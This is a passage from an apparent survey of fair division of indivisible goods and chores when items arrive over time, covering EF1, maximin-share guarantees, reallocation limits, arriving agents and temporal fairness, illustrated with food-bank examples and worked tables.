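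If a food bank asks charities to score each crate from 1 to 5, Yang's bound for 10,000 crates is about 50,000 moves, while the closer count for double round-robin allows 990,000. The advantage disappears once m reaches about √T, and if every good has a different value, the bound is no better than rebuilding everything. Yang calls the algorithm optimal for constant m because of the linear lower bound. The six-good blocks do not establish this, because their values keep growing and m grows with them.

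No earlier goods need to be moved if each good has a fixed value and every agent values it at either that amount or zero. Yang gives each new good to the agent with the least valuable bundle among those who want it. Agents only receive goods they want, so nobody values a bundle more than its owner does. No one who wants the new good therefore envied its recipient before she got it, and removing that good eliminates any new envy. Agents who do not want the good value her bundle the same as before.

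These savings depend on being free to choose which goods to move. Yang also considers goods arranged in a line in order of arrival, such as library bookshelves, where each agent must hold a consecutive block. Even if all goods are identical, every boundary between blocks shifts as the line grows, so a good that starts in the last agent's block later passes to the agent before her, and so on. This takes order nT adjustments. If values differ, EF1 can require order T² adjustments, even for two agents who value every good at 0 or 1. No method can then improve on rebuilding the allocation every round by more than a constant factor.

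### Moves that leave nobody worse off

Even a few moves can leave an agent worse off. Suppose good t in the 16-good run is worth t to everyone. In round 4, agent 3 gives up good 3 and gets good 2, so the value of her bundle falls from 3 to 2. In *Online Fair Division with Upgrade Recourse*, Huang and Teh (2026) study two versions of a rule that allows any number of moves, as long as none leaves an agent worse off.

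Under item-level upgrades, an agent must keep each good she holds or receive a separate replacement for it that she values at least as much. Bundle-level upgrades require only that the total value of her bundle not fall. Exchanging two goods worth 3 each for one worth 7 satisfies the bundle-level rule but not the item-level rule.

EF1 is possible even under the stricter item-level rule. Huang and Teh assign each turn in an infinite picking sequence to an agent in advance. When a good arrives, the owner of the first turn compares it with the good she holds for that turn, keeps the one she prefers and passes the other to the next turn. Each later owner does the same, and the good left at the end goes to a new turn. This procedure, called insertion, produces the same allocation as if the agents had picked in that order from all the goods so far. If the turns rotate as in round-robin, the allocation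 is EF1 after every round. Insertion can take up to T(T − 1)/2 moves, and it reaches that maximum of 120 in the 16-good run. Huang and Teh leave better bounds to future work. Yang's layers already obey the item-level rule, because every swap improves the good an agent holds in that layer. Order mT moves are therefore enough when there are few different values.

Huang and Teh mainly ask what fraction of her maximin share each agent can be guaranteed. If every allocation must also be EF1, the best possible fraction under item-level upgrades is 1/n. An example with two agents shows why. They start with ten goods, each worth 1 to both agents, and EF1 requires a five-five split. Then a good worth 10 to both arrives. Each agent's maximin share becomes 10, since one bundle could hold the new good and the other the ten small ones. But whoever gets the new good can release only one small good in exchange,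 because every good she gives up must be replaced. The other agent therefore ends up with at most 6. With more small goods and a correspondingly larger last good, the fraction of her maximin share that she receives approaches one half.

If EF1 is not required, an uneven order of turns can guarantee a larger fraction of the maximin share. For two agents, repeating the order 1, 2, 2 guarantees two thirds, the best possible under item-level upgrades. In the example, agent 1 gets the large good and three small ones, and agent 2 gets seven small ones. For three agents, the best fraction is one half.

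When n agents take turns picking goods, the largest fraction α of her maximin share that each agent can secure is close to 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), or about 0.34 for ten agents. If the agents take their first turns in the order 1 to n, i − 1 goods are gone when agent i first picks. She need only compare her bundle with a division of the remaining goods into n − i + 1 bundles, so she needs about α/(n − i + 1) of the turns from then on. Over all agents, these fractions of the turns add up to α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which cannot exceed 1.

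Bundle-level upgrades allow much stronger guarantees, because an agent who receives a large good can release many small ones. For two agents, Huang and Teh achieve the full maximin share, EFX and Pareto efficiency after every round. (An allocation is Pareto efficient if no other allocation makes one agent better off without making another worse off.) For n ≥ 3 agents, they guarantee EF1 and a fraction (n − 1)/(2n − 3) of the maximin share, which is two thirds for three agents and above one half for any number. Envy-cycle elimination also satisfies the bundle-level rule, but an agent's maximin share can rise faster than the value of her bundle.

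For three or more agents, no deterministic algorithm that obeys the bundle-level rule can guarantee more than 10/11 of the maximin share, even if all agents have the same values. In Huang and Teh's example, the allocator must give some agent a bundle worth at least 72 before the last good arrives to meet the guarantee. After it arrives, any allocation that beats 10/11 would have to reduce the value of her bundle to 66. Some allocation would then give every agent their full maximin share, but reaching it would make this agent worse off.

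The conflict between EF1 and the maximin share disappears for chores. An agent's maximin share is then the lowest cost she can guarantee herself by dividing the chores into n bundles and taking the most costly one. Each round, one agent takes on an extra chore, and every chore an agent already has must either stay with her or be replaced by a different one that costs her no more. Huang and Teh (2026) prove in *Online Fair Division of Chores with Upgrade Recourse* that insertion with rotating turns is EF1 after every round and keeps each agent's cost within 2 − 1/n times her maximin share.

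The cost limit follows from EF1. Without one of her chores, an agent's bundle costs her no more than anyone else's. Her full bundle therefore costs at most the average bundle plus (n − 1)/n times the cost of that chore, and neither the average bundle nor a single chore costs more than her maximin share. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee a lower factor under this rule without information about the future. If chores can never move, the best possible factor is essentially n, and giving every chore to the same person achieves it.

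## What happens when agents join or goods are lost?

The charities that a food bank serves can change, and food that a charity already holds can spoil. Either event can break EF1 without any new good arriving. If an agent joins with nothing, the allocation violates EF1 as soon as someone else holds two goods the newcomer wants, because removing one still leaves the other.

Most work on arriving agents concerns resources that the allocator can split, such as the processor time and memory of a shared computing cluster.

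### Keeping a reserve for later arrivals

*No Agent Left Behind* (Kash, Procaccia and Shah, 2014) models n agents who arrive one at a time and stay. Each needs resources in fixed proportions, so an agent whose task uses twice as much processor time as memory gains nothing from extra memory alone. The allocator knows n and can add to an agent's share later but can never take anything back, so it has to hold resources in reserve.

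Holding everything until the last agent arrives would be fair but wasteful. Kash and colleagues therefore require that after k of the n agents have arrived, no division of a k/n fraction of each resource among them could make one better off and none worse off. They prove that this efficiency requirement can conflict with envy-freeness once there are three agents and two resources. Suppose agent 1 needs nine times as large a fraction of resource A as of resource B, and agent 2 needs the reverse. After these two of the three agents arrive, efficiency requires the allocator to have handed out at least 2/3 of one resource. If each agent held less than 3/5 of her main resource, the total use of either resource would be below 3/5 + (1/9)(3/5) = 2/3. So at least one agent, say agent 1, has at least 3/5 of her main resource, which is A. If agent 3 then has the same needs as agent 1, she can get at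 most 2/5 of A, and she envies agent 1.

Kash and colleagues give two mechanisms, each relaxing one of the two requirements. Dynamic DRF ("dominant resource fairness") is efficient but lets an agent envy someone who arrived before her if that person has received nothing since she arrived. Cautious LP allows no envy and hands out only as much as it can without risking envy later, whatever the remaining agents need. Under both, every agent likes her share at least as much as 1/n of each resource, and nobody can gain by misreporting her needs.

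### Trimming a few shares at each arrival

An allocator that can take resources back could give everyone an equal share after every arrival, but only by cutting every existing share each time. Each cut may interrupt a running job in a computing cluster. In *Dynamic Fair Division with Minimal Disruptions*, Friedman, Psomas and Vardi (2015) therefore limit how many agents' shares can be cut when someone arrives, and call each cut a disruption. Their model has one resource of size 1, and every part of it is worth the same to everyone. With t agents present, the fair share is 1/t. The fairness ratio is the smallest share divided by the fair share, taken at the moment when this is lowest.

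*Dynamic Fair Resource Division* (Vardi, Psomas and Friedman, 2022) shows why it helps to plan ahead, using a case with three agents in which each arrival may disrupt only one existing agent's share. Halving the largest share each time gives 1/2 and 1/2, then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the smallest share ends up at 3/4 of the fair share of 1/3. Starting with 4/7 and 3/7 is better. When the third agent arrives, the allocator halves the larger share, leaving 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. The smallest share is 6/7 of the fair share in both rounds, which is the best possible.

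The general algorithm has a target ratio σ. When agent t arrives, she gets σ/t, and the allocator cuts the d largest shares to σ/t. Each arrival therefore creates d + 1 shares of the same size, and after t arrivals the shares in use come from about the last t/(d + 1) arrivals. Their sum approaches σ(d + 1) ln((d + 1)/d) from below as t grows. Since the shares cannot add up to more than 1, the largest ratio the algorithm can guarantee for any number of agents is 1/((d + 1) ln((d + 1)/d)). Vardi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a higher ratio.

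| Disruptions allowed | Smallest share, as a fraction of the fair share |
|---|---|
| 1 every 3 arrivals | 0.541 |
| 1 every 2 arrivals | 0.607 |
| 1 per arrival | 0.721 |
| 2 per arrival | 0.822 |
| 5 per arrival | 0.914 |
| 10 per arrival | 0.954 |
| 50 per arrival | 0.990 |

The first few disruptions make the most difference. The number of agents has little effect on the ratio. With one disruption per arrival, it is 0.727 for 100 agents and 0.721 for a billion. Departures require no disruptions, because the departing agent's share is enough to restore the allocation for the remaining agents.

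The first two rows come from the harder case, which the same three authors introduced in *Controlled Dynamic Fair Division* (2017). If some arrivals allow no disruption, the allocator needs a reserve again, since otherwise the newcomer would get nothing. But fairness declines only logarithmically with the number of arrivals between disruptions. With one disruption every 20,000 arrivals, each agent still gets about a tenth of her fair share. With no disruptions and at most 100 agents, the allocator can give the t-th agent a share proportional to 1/t, which guarantees each agent 0.19 of her fair share. In *Dynamic Weighted Fairness with Minimal Disruptions*, Im, Moseley and colleagues minimise the total number of disruptions as jobs arrive and leave, without limiting the number per arrival.

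These ratios depend on everyone valuing the resource in the same way. Li, Li and Li (2018), in *Dynamic Fair Division Problem with General Valuations*, let agents prefer different parts of it. When agent i arrives, the algorithm divides each earlier agent's share into i parts that its owner values equally, and the newcomer takes her favourite part. Its previous owner loses 1/i of her share's value, and the newcomer gets at least 1/i of what she thinks any earlier share is worth. With n agents, each agent's share is then worth at least 1/n as much to her as anyone else's. This is a weak guarantee, but no algorithm that takes from only one agent per arrival can improve on it by more than a factor of order log n. Their second algorithm gives every agent her proportional share to within a factor of order log n.

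### When the goods are whole and the agents leave

Trimming works because the owner of a divisible share can give up a little of everything in it. With indivisible goods, the first agent may take exactly the goods the second agent wants. *Online Fair Division: Towards Ex-Post Constant MMS Guarantees* (Kulkarni, Mehta and Shahkar, 2025) studies agents who arrive one at a time, take a bundle and leave. Suppose two agents share 100 goods. Agent 1 values each at 1, so her maximin share is 50, and guaranteeing her even a twenty-fifth of it means giving her two goods. Agent 2 may value only those two, in which case her maximin share is 1 and she gets nothing. With more goods, the same argument rules out guaranteeing any fixed positive fraction. EF1 also fails, because agent 2 still envies agent 1 after one of the two goods is removed. PROP1 fails if agent 1 has taken at least three goods and agent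 2 wants only those.

Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the allocator knows how many agents will come and that each belongs to one of k types with known valuations. An adversary chooses the order in which the types arrive. Their algorithm guarantees every agent 1/k of her maximin share. For each type, it keeps a list of reserved bundles that are worth enough to that type, and a bundle can be on several lists. An arriving agent takes a bundle from her type's list, and the algorithm deletes it from the others. If her list is empty, the algorithm fills a bag with unreserved goods until some type that still needs bundles values it enough. She takes the bag if it is worth enough to her. Otherwise the algorithm adds it to the lists of the types that value it enough and fills another.

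Once a type's list has as many bundles as there are agents still to come, it needs no more. Each arrival removes at most one bundle from the list and reduces the number of agents still to come by one, so the list stays long enough.

With k types of agents, no algorithm can guarantee more than 2/(√k − 2) of the maximin share, even if all values are 0 or 1. For 100 types this limit is a quarter, while the algorithm guarantees a hundredth. The proof uses a first agent who values many goods and other types who each value exactly n. If the first agent gets more than the limit allows, some type loses two of its n goods. The adversary then sends only agents of that type, so n − 1 agents must share the n − 2 goods they value, and at least one gets none of them.

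If the types are instead drawn independently at random, Kulkarni and colleagues guarantee close to half the maximin share with high probability, provided that there are many agents and no type is too rare. The algorithm can learn the probabilities from the early arrivals. With n agents and k types, they guarantee a third of the maximin share if n is at least 59 and the rarest type has probability at least k/n^0.2. Since the rarest type has probability at most 1/k, the second condition requires at least k¹⁰ agents, which is 1,024 for two types and 59,049 for three.

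### Repairing an allocation one good at a time

A newcomer's prospects are better if the earlier agents are still present and can hand over goods. In *Fair Division in a Variable Setting*, Chandramouleeswaran, Nimbhorkar and Rathi (2026) start from any allocation and try to reach EF1 by moving one good at a time without causing new unfairness. To measure agent i's EF1 violation towards agent j, they take i's value for j's bundle, after removing the good that lowers that value most, and subtract i's value for her own bundle. A positive result is a violation. A transfer of one good is valid if no violation appears or grows. The EF1-Restoration problem is to decide whether a sequence of valid transfers can lead from a given allocation to an EF1 one.

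If all agents have the same monotone valuation, the answer is always yes. A greedy algorithm finds the agent whose bundle would be worth the most after losing its best good, and moves that good to the agent with the least valuable bundle.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 share eight goods and agent 3 joins with nothing. The table lists the goods by their values. The brackets show each bundle's total value, then its value without its best good.

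| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 joins | 6, 5, 4, 3 (18; 12) | 7, 4, 4, 2 (17; 10) | nothing (0; 0) |
| First transfer | 5, 4, 3 (12; 7) | 7, 4, 4, 2 (17; 10) | 6 (6; 0) |
| Second transfer | 5, 4, 3 (12; 7) | 4, 4, 2 (10; 6) | 7, 6 (13; 6) |

Agent 1 would have the most left after giving up a good, so she gives up the one worth 6. Agent 2 would then have the most left, so she gives up the good worth 7. The poorest agent now has goods worth 10, and every bundle is worth at most 7 without its best good, so the allocation is EF1. Rerunning round-robin on all eight goods, with agent 1 picking first, would have moved at least four of them.

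The same rule applies when goods are lost. If agent 3 never joins and agent 2 loses the good worth 7 and one of those worth 4, her remaining goods are worth 6, while agent 1's bundle is worth 12 even without its best good. Moving the good worth 6 from agent 1 to agent 2 leaves both with 12.

Each transfer is valid for two reasons. First, without the good she has just received, the receiver has her old bundle, which was the least valuable of all. If the allocation was not yet EF1, the giver's remaining bundle is also worth more than this old bundle, so nobody's envy of the receiver violates EF1. Second, the giver was chosen so that what she keeps is worth at least as much as any other bundle without its best good, so her envy of others doesn't violate EF1. An agent who receives a good therefore never becomes a giver later, so each good moves at most once and the number of transfers cannot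 exceed the number of goods.

A mirrored version of the rule works for chores. For a mixture of goods and chores, it can be impossible to start. Chandramouleeswaran and colleagues give an example in which four agents value 17 items identically and there is only one violation, but every transfer or exchange creates a new violation.

A food bank that expects more deliveries may not need transfers. As in envy-cycle elimination, giving a new good to an agent whom nobody envies creates no new violation. The food bank can therefore give the next crates to the newcomer until someone envies her, although she has to wait for them to arrive.

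### Why the shortest repair is hard to find

The greedy rule can move more goods than necessary. Suppose one charity holds two goods worth 30, three worth 20 and sixty worth 1, and two charities join. The rule gives one newcomer goods worth 30, 20 and 20, and the other goods worth 30 and 20. The first charity's sixty small goods are still worth 59 after removing one, which is more than the second newcomer's 50, so five small goods must also move to that newcomer, for a total of ten transfers. Giving both goods worth 30 to one newcomer and all three worth 20 to the other takes only five transfers, which are all valid in a suitable order, and leaves every charity with goods worth 60.

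Finding the better plan means splitting numbers into groups with equal sums. Chandramouleeswaran and colleagues use this to prove that minimising the number of valid transfers is NP-hard, even when all agents have the same additive valuation. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve a large family of other problems that have no known fast algorithm.

When valuations differ, there may be no valid route. *Reaching Fairness by Reallocating Goods* (Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five goods, all worth 0 or 1. Agents 1 and 2 hold two goods each, and each values only the other's goods and the one good that agent 3 holds. Agent 3 values everything. EF1 fails between agents 1 and 2 in both directions, and swapping one good each would fix this, but no first transfer is valid. If agent 1 gives a good to agent 2, agent 2 holds three goods and agent 3 only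 one. If agent 1 gives it to agent 3 instead, agent 3 holds two goods that agent 2 wants, while agent 2 has nothing she values. The same happens with agents 1 and 2 reversed. If agent 3 gives away her only good, she has nothing while the recipient holds three goods.

Deciding whether a valid route exists is NP-hard when every good is worth 0 or 1, even if only one agent is unhappy at the start. In the proof by Chandramouleeswaran and colleagues, that agent can catch up only by collecting k goods from others. Some other agents hold nothing they want and each value two particular goods, so EF1 would fail if the unhappy agent received both. Finding k goods that include no such pair is the same problem as choosing k points in a network with no two linked. If valuations need not be additive, but each extra good still adds 0 or 1, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is harder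 still.

If at most two agents want each good, and goods may go only to agents who want them, a valid route always exists. A fast algorithm finds one whose length exceeds the minimum by an amount that does not depend on the number of agents.

### Exchanges, and routes to a chosen allocation

Yuen and colleagues study repair using only one-for-one exchanges. One exchange solves the five-good example. But exchanges never change how many goods anyone has, so they can't help a newcomer who has none, and an agent who has lost all but one of her goods would still have only one. They make more sense for shift schedules or rooms, where the number each person has must stay fixed.

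Repair can end at any EF1 allocation, but a food bank might want to move from one EF1 allocation to a specific other one, with every step also EF1. Igarashi and colleagues showed in 2024 that exchanges can always do this for two agents with identical values or with values of 0 and 1, if each agent has the same number of goods in both allocations, but that it can be impossible in general. Frank and Suksompong found that a route may not exist even if the intermediate allocations need only be EFk. They also proved that deciding whether an EF1 route exists is NP-hard, even for two agents. When one does exist, the shortest can require a number of exchanges proportional to the square of the number of goods, although a linear number would be enough without the fairness requirement.

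If transfers are allowed as well as exchanges, agents with identical additive values can move from any EF1 allocation to any other through allocations that are all EF1. They can therefore start from any allocation, use the greedy repair to reach an EF1 allocation, and then move to whichever EF1 allocation the food bank prefers. With values of 0 and 1, such a route between EF1 allocations may not exist for five or more agents, but transfers alone are enough if the intermediate allocations need only be EF2.

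### Counting only the goods that change hands

A food bank that makes all its changes overnight does not need the allocation to be fair partway through. Bredereck and colleagues therefore ask only whether changing the owners of at most k goods can produce an EF1 allocation. This counts each moved good once, whereas a sequence of valid transfers may move the same good several times. Dropping the conditions on intermediate steps makes more repairs possible, but the best one is still not easy to find. The table shows how hard the question is when agents have additive valuations.

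| Values | Two agents | Three agents, or any larger fixed number | Any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Identical | fast algorithm | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| 0 or 1 | fast algorithm | fast algorithm | NP-hard |
| Identical, and 0 or 1 | fast algorithm | fast algorithm | fast algorithm |

An EF1 allocation is easy to find from scratch, so the difficulty comes from having to stay close to the current allocation. When the number of moves is limited, EF1 is nearly as hard to reach as full envy-freeness or EFX. The only exception in the table is the case of two agents with identical values, where EF1 is easier to reach than the two stricter standards, which are NP-hard.

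Small repairs are still practical because a computer can check every option. With five charities and 50 crates, there are 19,600 ways to give two crates new owners and about 1.25 million ways to reassign three. For ten crates, the number is about 10¹⁶. Larger repairs are also manageable if there are few charities and they score crates on a short scale of whole numbers, because the running time of an algorithm by Bredereck and colleagues then grows only polynomially with the number of crates.

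## If the whole sequence is known, can each good be placed once and for all?

All the repairs described so far move goods that somebody already holds. If a food bank knows which goods will arrive and in what order, it can always avoid such moves by planning ahead when there are two agents, but sometimes can't when there are three or more.

A plan that makes only the final allocation fair can leave earlier ones unfair. The food bank could use round-robin picking to compute an EF1 allocation of the whole day's goods, but this method doesn't account for when each good arrives. Suppose two agents both value each of the first ten goods at 1 and the eleventh at 11. Giving the first ten goods to agent 1 and the last to agent 2 leaves a final envy of 1, the lowest possible. But agent 2 has nothing for the first ten rounds, so EF1 fails from round 2 to round 10.

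Elkind, Lam and colleagues introduced temporal EF1 in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2024) to rule out such plans. Alternating the small goods between the agents keeps the allocation EF1 after every round but leaves a final envy of 11. If several goods arrive in the same round, the allocator can place them one at a time, so results for one good per round also apply.

### Envy Balancing for two agents

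*Achieving a Fairer Future by Changing the Past* gives a method, Envy Balancing, that always finds a temporal EF1 allocation for two agents. The method plans the whole sequence before allocating anything, so it can change the plan without reallocating any goods. The plan divides the rounds into blocks, and both agents start each block with an empty pile.

1. Add the next good to the pile of an agent whom the other does not envy, counting only goods from the current block.
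2. If each agent now prefers the other's pile, swap the two piles. Goods from earlier blocks stay where they are.
3. If neither agent envies the other's pile, close the block and start a new one.
4. Once the plan covers every good, start the real allocation and give each good to its planned owner as it arrives.

The table shows the method for six goods. The last two columns give each agent's values for both bundles in the real allocation.

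| Round | Value to agents 1 / 2 | Planned piles of agents 1 / 2 in the block | Final owner | Agent 1: own / other bundle | Agent 2: own / other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 / 5 | {1} / nothing | agent 2 | 0 / 5 | 5 / 0 |
| 2 | 2 / 3 | {1} / {2} | agent 1 | 2 / 5 | 5 / 3 |
| 3 | 4 / 1 | {1} / {2, 3}, then swapped | agent 1 | 6 / 5 | 5 / 4 |
| 4 | 6 / 3 | {4} / nothing | agent 1 | 12 / 5 | 5 / 7 |
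| 5 | 2 / 2 | {4} / {5} | agent 2 | 12 / 7 | 7 / 7 |
| 6 | 3 / 4 | {4} / {5, 6} | agent 2 | 12 / 10 | 11 / 7 |

After good 3 arrives, agent 1 values the pile {2, 3} at 6 and good 1 at 5, while agent 2 values them at 4 and 5. Each prefers the other's pile, so the plan swaps the piles and closes the block. The second block closes without a swap because each agent already has the pile she prefers.

While a block is open, exactly one agent envies the other, so both weakly prefer the same pile. The next good always goes to the other pile. This keeps the piles close in value, in the sense that for each agent, removing some single good from the pile she prefers makes it worth no more than the other. This is true after the first good. When a new good is added to the less popular pile, an agent who still prefers the old favourite does so by a smaller margin, so the same removal works. If her preference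 has reversed, removing the new good is enough.

This argument does not depend on who owns which pile, so the allocation of an open block's goods is EF1 after every round, even if a later swap changes their owners in the plan. Closed blocks are envy-free, so adding them to both sides of the comparison preserves EF1.

The allocator needs to know the future only to decide which agent gets which pile, but it needs that knowledge from the first round. If good 3 had been worth 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2, there would have been no swap, and good 1 would have gone to agent 1. *Online Fair Division Meets Reordering Buffers* (2026) proves that a deterministic rule cannot guarantee temporal EF1 for two agents even if only the last three goods are hidden when it allocates the first one. This holds even when only three different values occur.

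### A sequence that defeats every plan for three agents

*Achieving a Fairer Future by Changing the Past* gives a sequence of 23 goods for three agents that has no temporal EF1 allocation. These are the values of the first ten goods.

| Good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4, 5 and 6 (each) | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.15 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Agent 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
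| Agent 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.25 | 100 | 110 | 120 |

The sequence relies on the fact that a new good cannot go to an agent whom someone already envies if everyone values it at least as much as any earlier good. Removing the new good would leave the same bundle that caused the envy. So if every agent is envied by someone, no one can receive such a good.

Goods 8, 9 and 10 must go to three different agents, because they are worth far more than everything before them. Whoever gets good 8 then envies the other two. Agent 2 can avoid being envied at this point only by taking good 8 herself, which requires that nobody envies her after round 7. Only one division of goods 1, 2, 3 and 7 allows this: agent 1 has good 1, agent 2 has good 3, and agent 3 has goods 2 and 7. (Each agent also has one of goods 4, 5 and 6.) But as Elkind and colleagues explain, after six more goods, in round 16, either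 agent 1 or agent 3 envies agent 2 in every allocation that has stayed EF1.

Because of this envy, agent 2 can't receive good 17 or good 20. She must receive one of goods 18 and 19, and one of goods 21 and 22. By then she envies both other agents, while one of them still envies her. Giving good 23 to any agent therefore violates EF1. Similar sequences exist for any larger number of agents.

The same sequence shows why informed algorithms may need a linear number of adjustments. There are finitely many ways to allocate 23 goods, and each violates EF1 by some positive amount. If the 23 goods arrive repeatedly, with their values multiplied by a large enough factor each time, the goods from earlier runs are worth too little to make up for any of these violations. Each run therefore forces at least one adjustment, for a total of at least ⌊T/23⌋. The values do not depend on what the algorithm does,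 so this bound holds even if the algorithm knows them in advance.

For chores, Envy Balancing still works with two agents, but nobody knows whether a temporal EF1 allocation always exists for three or more. Each chore must go to an agent who envies no one, rather than to one whom no one envies, as with goods. Elkind and colleagues found that the first items in the sequence do not restrict envy enough when they are chores instead of goods.

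### Restrictions that guarantee a plan

Elkind and colleagues identify three restrictions under which a temporal EF1 allocation exists for any number of agents, and give a fast algorithm for each.

Under the first, there are only two types of goods, such as food and clothing, and each agent values all goods of the same type equally, though different agents may value the types differently. The allocator gives out food in the order 1, 2, …, n and clothing in the reverse order, repeating each order when it ends. The opposite orders keep the allocation EF1, as in double round-robin.

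The second case is generalised binary values, where all agents who want a good value it equally and the rest value it at zero. Yang's rule of giving each good to the poorest agent who wants it already covers this case. Neither rule uses information about future goods.

In the third case, each agent's values rise until her favourite good arrives and fall afterwards. Demand for emergency supplies might follow this pattern as a storm approaches and passes, peaking at different times in different towns. The reverse case, where values fall and then rise, remains open. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (2026) looks for similar restrictions when some agents want an item that others would rather avoid.

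Elkind and colleagues prove that, without such a restriction, deciding whether a plan exists is NP-hard for three or more agents. They encode a logic puzzle in a set of goods that three agents value identically, so that the puzzle has a solution exactly when the goods can be split into three bundles of equal value. Another 21 goods follow, chosen much like those in the 23-good sequence. A computer search confirms that the allocator can place them all if and only if the three bundles are equal.

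Temporal EF1 can also conflict with Pareto efficiency, even with two agents and four goods. Suppose agent 1 values goods 1 and 2 at 2 each and goods 3 and 4 at 3 each, while agent 2 values goods 1 and 2 at 3 each and goods 3 and 4 at 2 each. Temporal EF1 requires the first two goods to go to different agents. Goods 3 and 4 must also be split, because EF1 would fail if one agent received both. Each agent therefore ends up with a bundle she values at 5. Giving goods 1 and 2 to agent 2 and goods 3 and 4 to agent 1 would leave each with a bundle she values at 6. That allocation is envy-free at the end, but it violates EF1 after two rounds, when agent 2 holds both goods and agent 1 holds none.

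Deciding whether some allocation is both temporal EF1 and Pareto efficient is NP-hard even for two agents. With generalised binary values, the poorest-first rule always produces such an allocation.

### Fairness within each day

Food banks often receive goods in daily batches, and a charity may look at both what it got today and its running total. Being fair on each day does not make the total fair. If a single crate arrives every day and always goes to agent 1, each day's allocation is EF1, but agent 2 never receives anything.

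*Temporal Fair Division* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2025) studies which daily and long-run guarantees can hold together. Its strongest standard, SD-EF1, requires EF1 for all additive values consistent with each agent's ranking of the goods. Round-robin picking satisfies SD-EF1 because the picks depend only on these rankings. SD-PROP1 strengthens PROP1 in the same way. The table shows combinations that the paper proves are always possible.

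| Case | Each day's goods | All goods so far |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | SD-EF1 | PROP1 after the last day |
| Same goods every day | SD-EF1 | SD-PROP1 after the last day |
| Everyone ranks the goods alike | SD-EF1 | SD-EF1 after the last day |
| Two agents | SD-EF1 | EF1 after every day |
| Two agents, same goods every day | SD-EF1 | SD-EF1 after every day |

The result for two agents extends Envy Balancing from single goods to batches. The allocator splits each day's goods into two bundles so that the day's allocation is SD-EF1 whichever agent gets which bundle. Each agent is free of envy under at least one of the two assignments, so the allocator can choose between the assignments each day to keep either agent from falling too far behind, just as it chooses who gets which pile in the original method.

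With more agents, the method starts from an imaginary version of each day's goods. It sorts each agent's values from highest to lowest, so that all agents rank the imaginary goods in the same order. It then divides each day's imaginary goods into groups of n, in that order. An algorithm by Biswas and Barman then finds an EF1 allocation over all days that gives each agent at most one good from each group.

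The imaginary allocation sets the order in which agents pick the real goods. For example, the owner of the day's fifth-best imaginary good picks fifth. Only four real goods have been taken by then, so she gets one worth at least as much to her as the imaginary good. This guarantees PROP1 over all days, but not EF1, because the other agents' real bundles may also be worth more to her than their imaginary ones. For three or more agents, it is still unknown whether EF1 on each day and EF1 over all days are always compatible.

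### When the same goods arrive every day

If the same goods arrive every day, the allocator can split them into n bundles and rotate the bundles among the agents. After n days everyone has had every bundle once, so there is no envy. Keeping the allocation EF1 in between is harder. For two days, it is enough for the agents to pick round-robin in the order 1, 2, …, n on the first day and in the reverse order on the second, even if the two days' goods differ. With three or more agents and more than two days, nobody knows whether a temporal EF1 allocation always exists.

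In *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling*, Choi and Li (2026) solve the three-day case where each day brings n goods and every agent must receive one a day. In their plan, the agents first take turns picking from the combined goods of days 1 and 2 until each has two. The allocator must then choose which of the two each agent gets on day 1, so that day 1 uses one copy of every good.

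The algorithm starts with any agent and schedules one of her goods for day 1. The other copy of that good must come on day 2, so the agent who owns it gets her other good on day 1. This continues until the chain returns to the first agent. On day 3, the agents pick in reverse order.

Repeating the same allocation every day would be simpler but may not be fair. Elkind and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some allocation can be repeated without violating EF1, even when there are only two days and the agents have identical values.

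### Holding goods before allocating them

Choi and Li also let the allocator hold goods for a limited number of rounds. If it can hold them for about half of the whole period, it can always achieve temporal EF1. It allocates everything from the first half at the midpoint and everything from the second half at the end, using round-robin picking both times but reversing the order the second time. But the agents then receive nothing for long periods. With 100 rounds, the allocator holds the first good for 49 rounds.

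When the same goods arrive every day, holding them for about n/2 days is enough. The allocator collects goods for half an n-day cycle and divides them so that nobody gets two copies of the same good. At the end of the cycle, it gives each agent the goods she still lacks, which removes all envy.

The first of these two allocations must be EF1. Choi and Li let the agents take turns, skipping goods they already have, but the result may not be EF1. Suppose four agents share two copies of each of six goods, and agent 4 values only goods a, b and c, equally. She may take a copy of a on her first turn, and the others may take every copy of b and c before her second. Agent 1 can then end up with a copy of each of these three goods, and agent 4 still envies her after one is removed. Biswas and Barman's algorithm can instead find an EF1 allocation that gives each agent at most one copy of each good.

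Even if goods can be held before they are allocated, the stricter standards, EFX and the maximin share, cannot always be met. Suppose again that goods worth 1, 1 and 2 to each of two agents arrive in that order, and that the first two must be allocated before the third arrives. Once those two are allocated, both standards require each agent to have one. The third good then leaves the agents with bundles worth 3 and 1. This violates EFX, as it did under the poorest-first rule, and also the maximin share, which is 2.

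### Minimising envy summed over all rounds

When no temporal EF1 allocation exists, an allocator can still try to keep envy small and brief. Goldberg, Robinson and Teh (2026), in *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items*, add up the maximum envy after every round. In the example with ten small goods and one large one, giving all the small goods to agent 1 gives a total of 1 + 2 + … + 10 + 1 = 56. Alternating them reduces the total to 5 + 11 = 16, the lowest possible for this order, although the final envy is 11 instead of 1.

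If two agents have identical values, the total envy over time is at least half the value of all the goods. Each good changes the difference between the two bundles by its own value, so the envy just before it arrives and the envy just after add up to at least that value. For n agents with identical values, the total envy is at least 1 − 1/n of the value of all the goods.

Finding the best plan is NP-hard, even when values are identical or are all 0 or 1. In both cases, no fast algorithm can guarantee a total within any constant factor of the optimum unless P = NP. Goldberg and colleagues prove this by adding many worthless goods to the end of a sequence. If the earlier goods can be divided without envy, the extra rounds add nothing to the total. Otherwise, the remaining envy is counted again in each extra round. An algorithm that came close to the optimum could therefore be used to determine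 whether an envy-free division exists, which is itself a hard problem.

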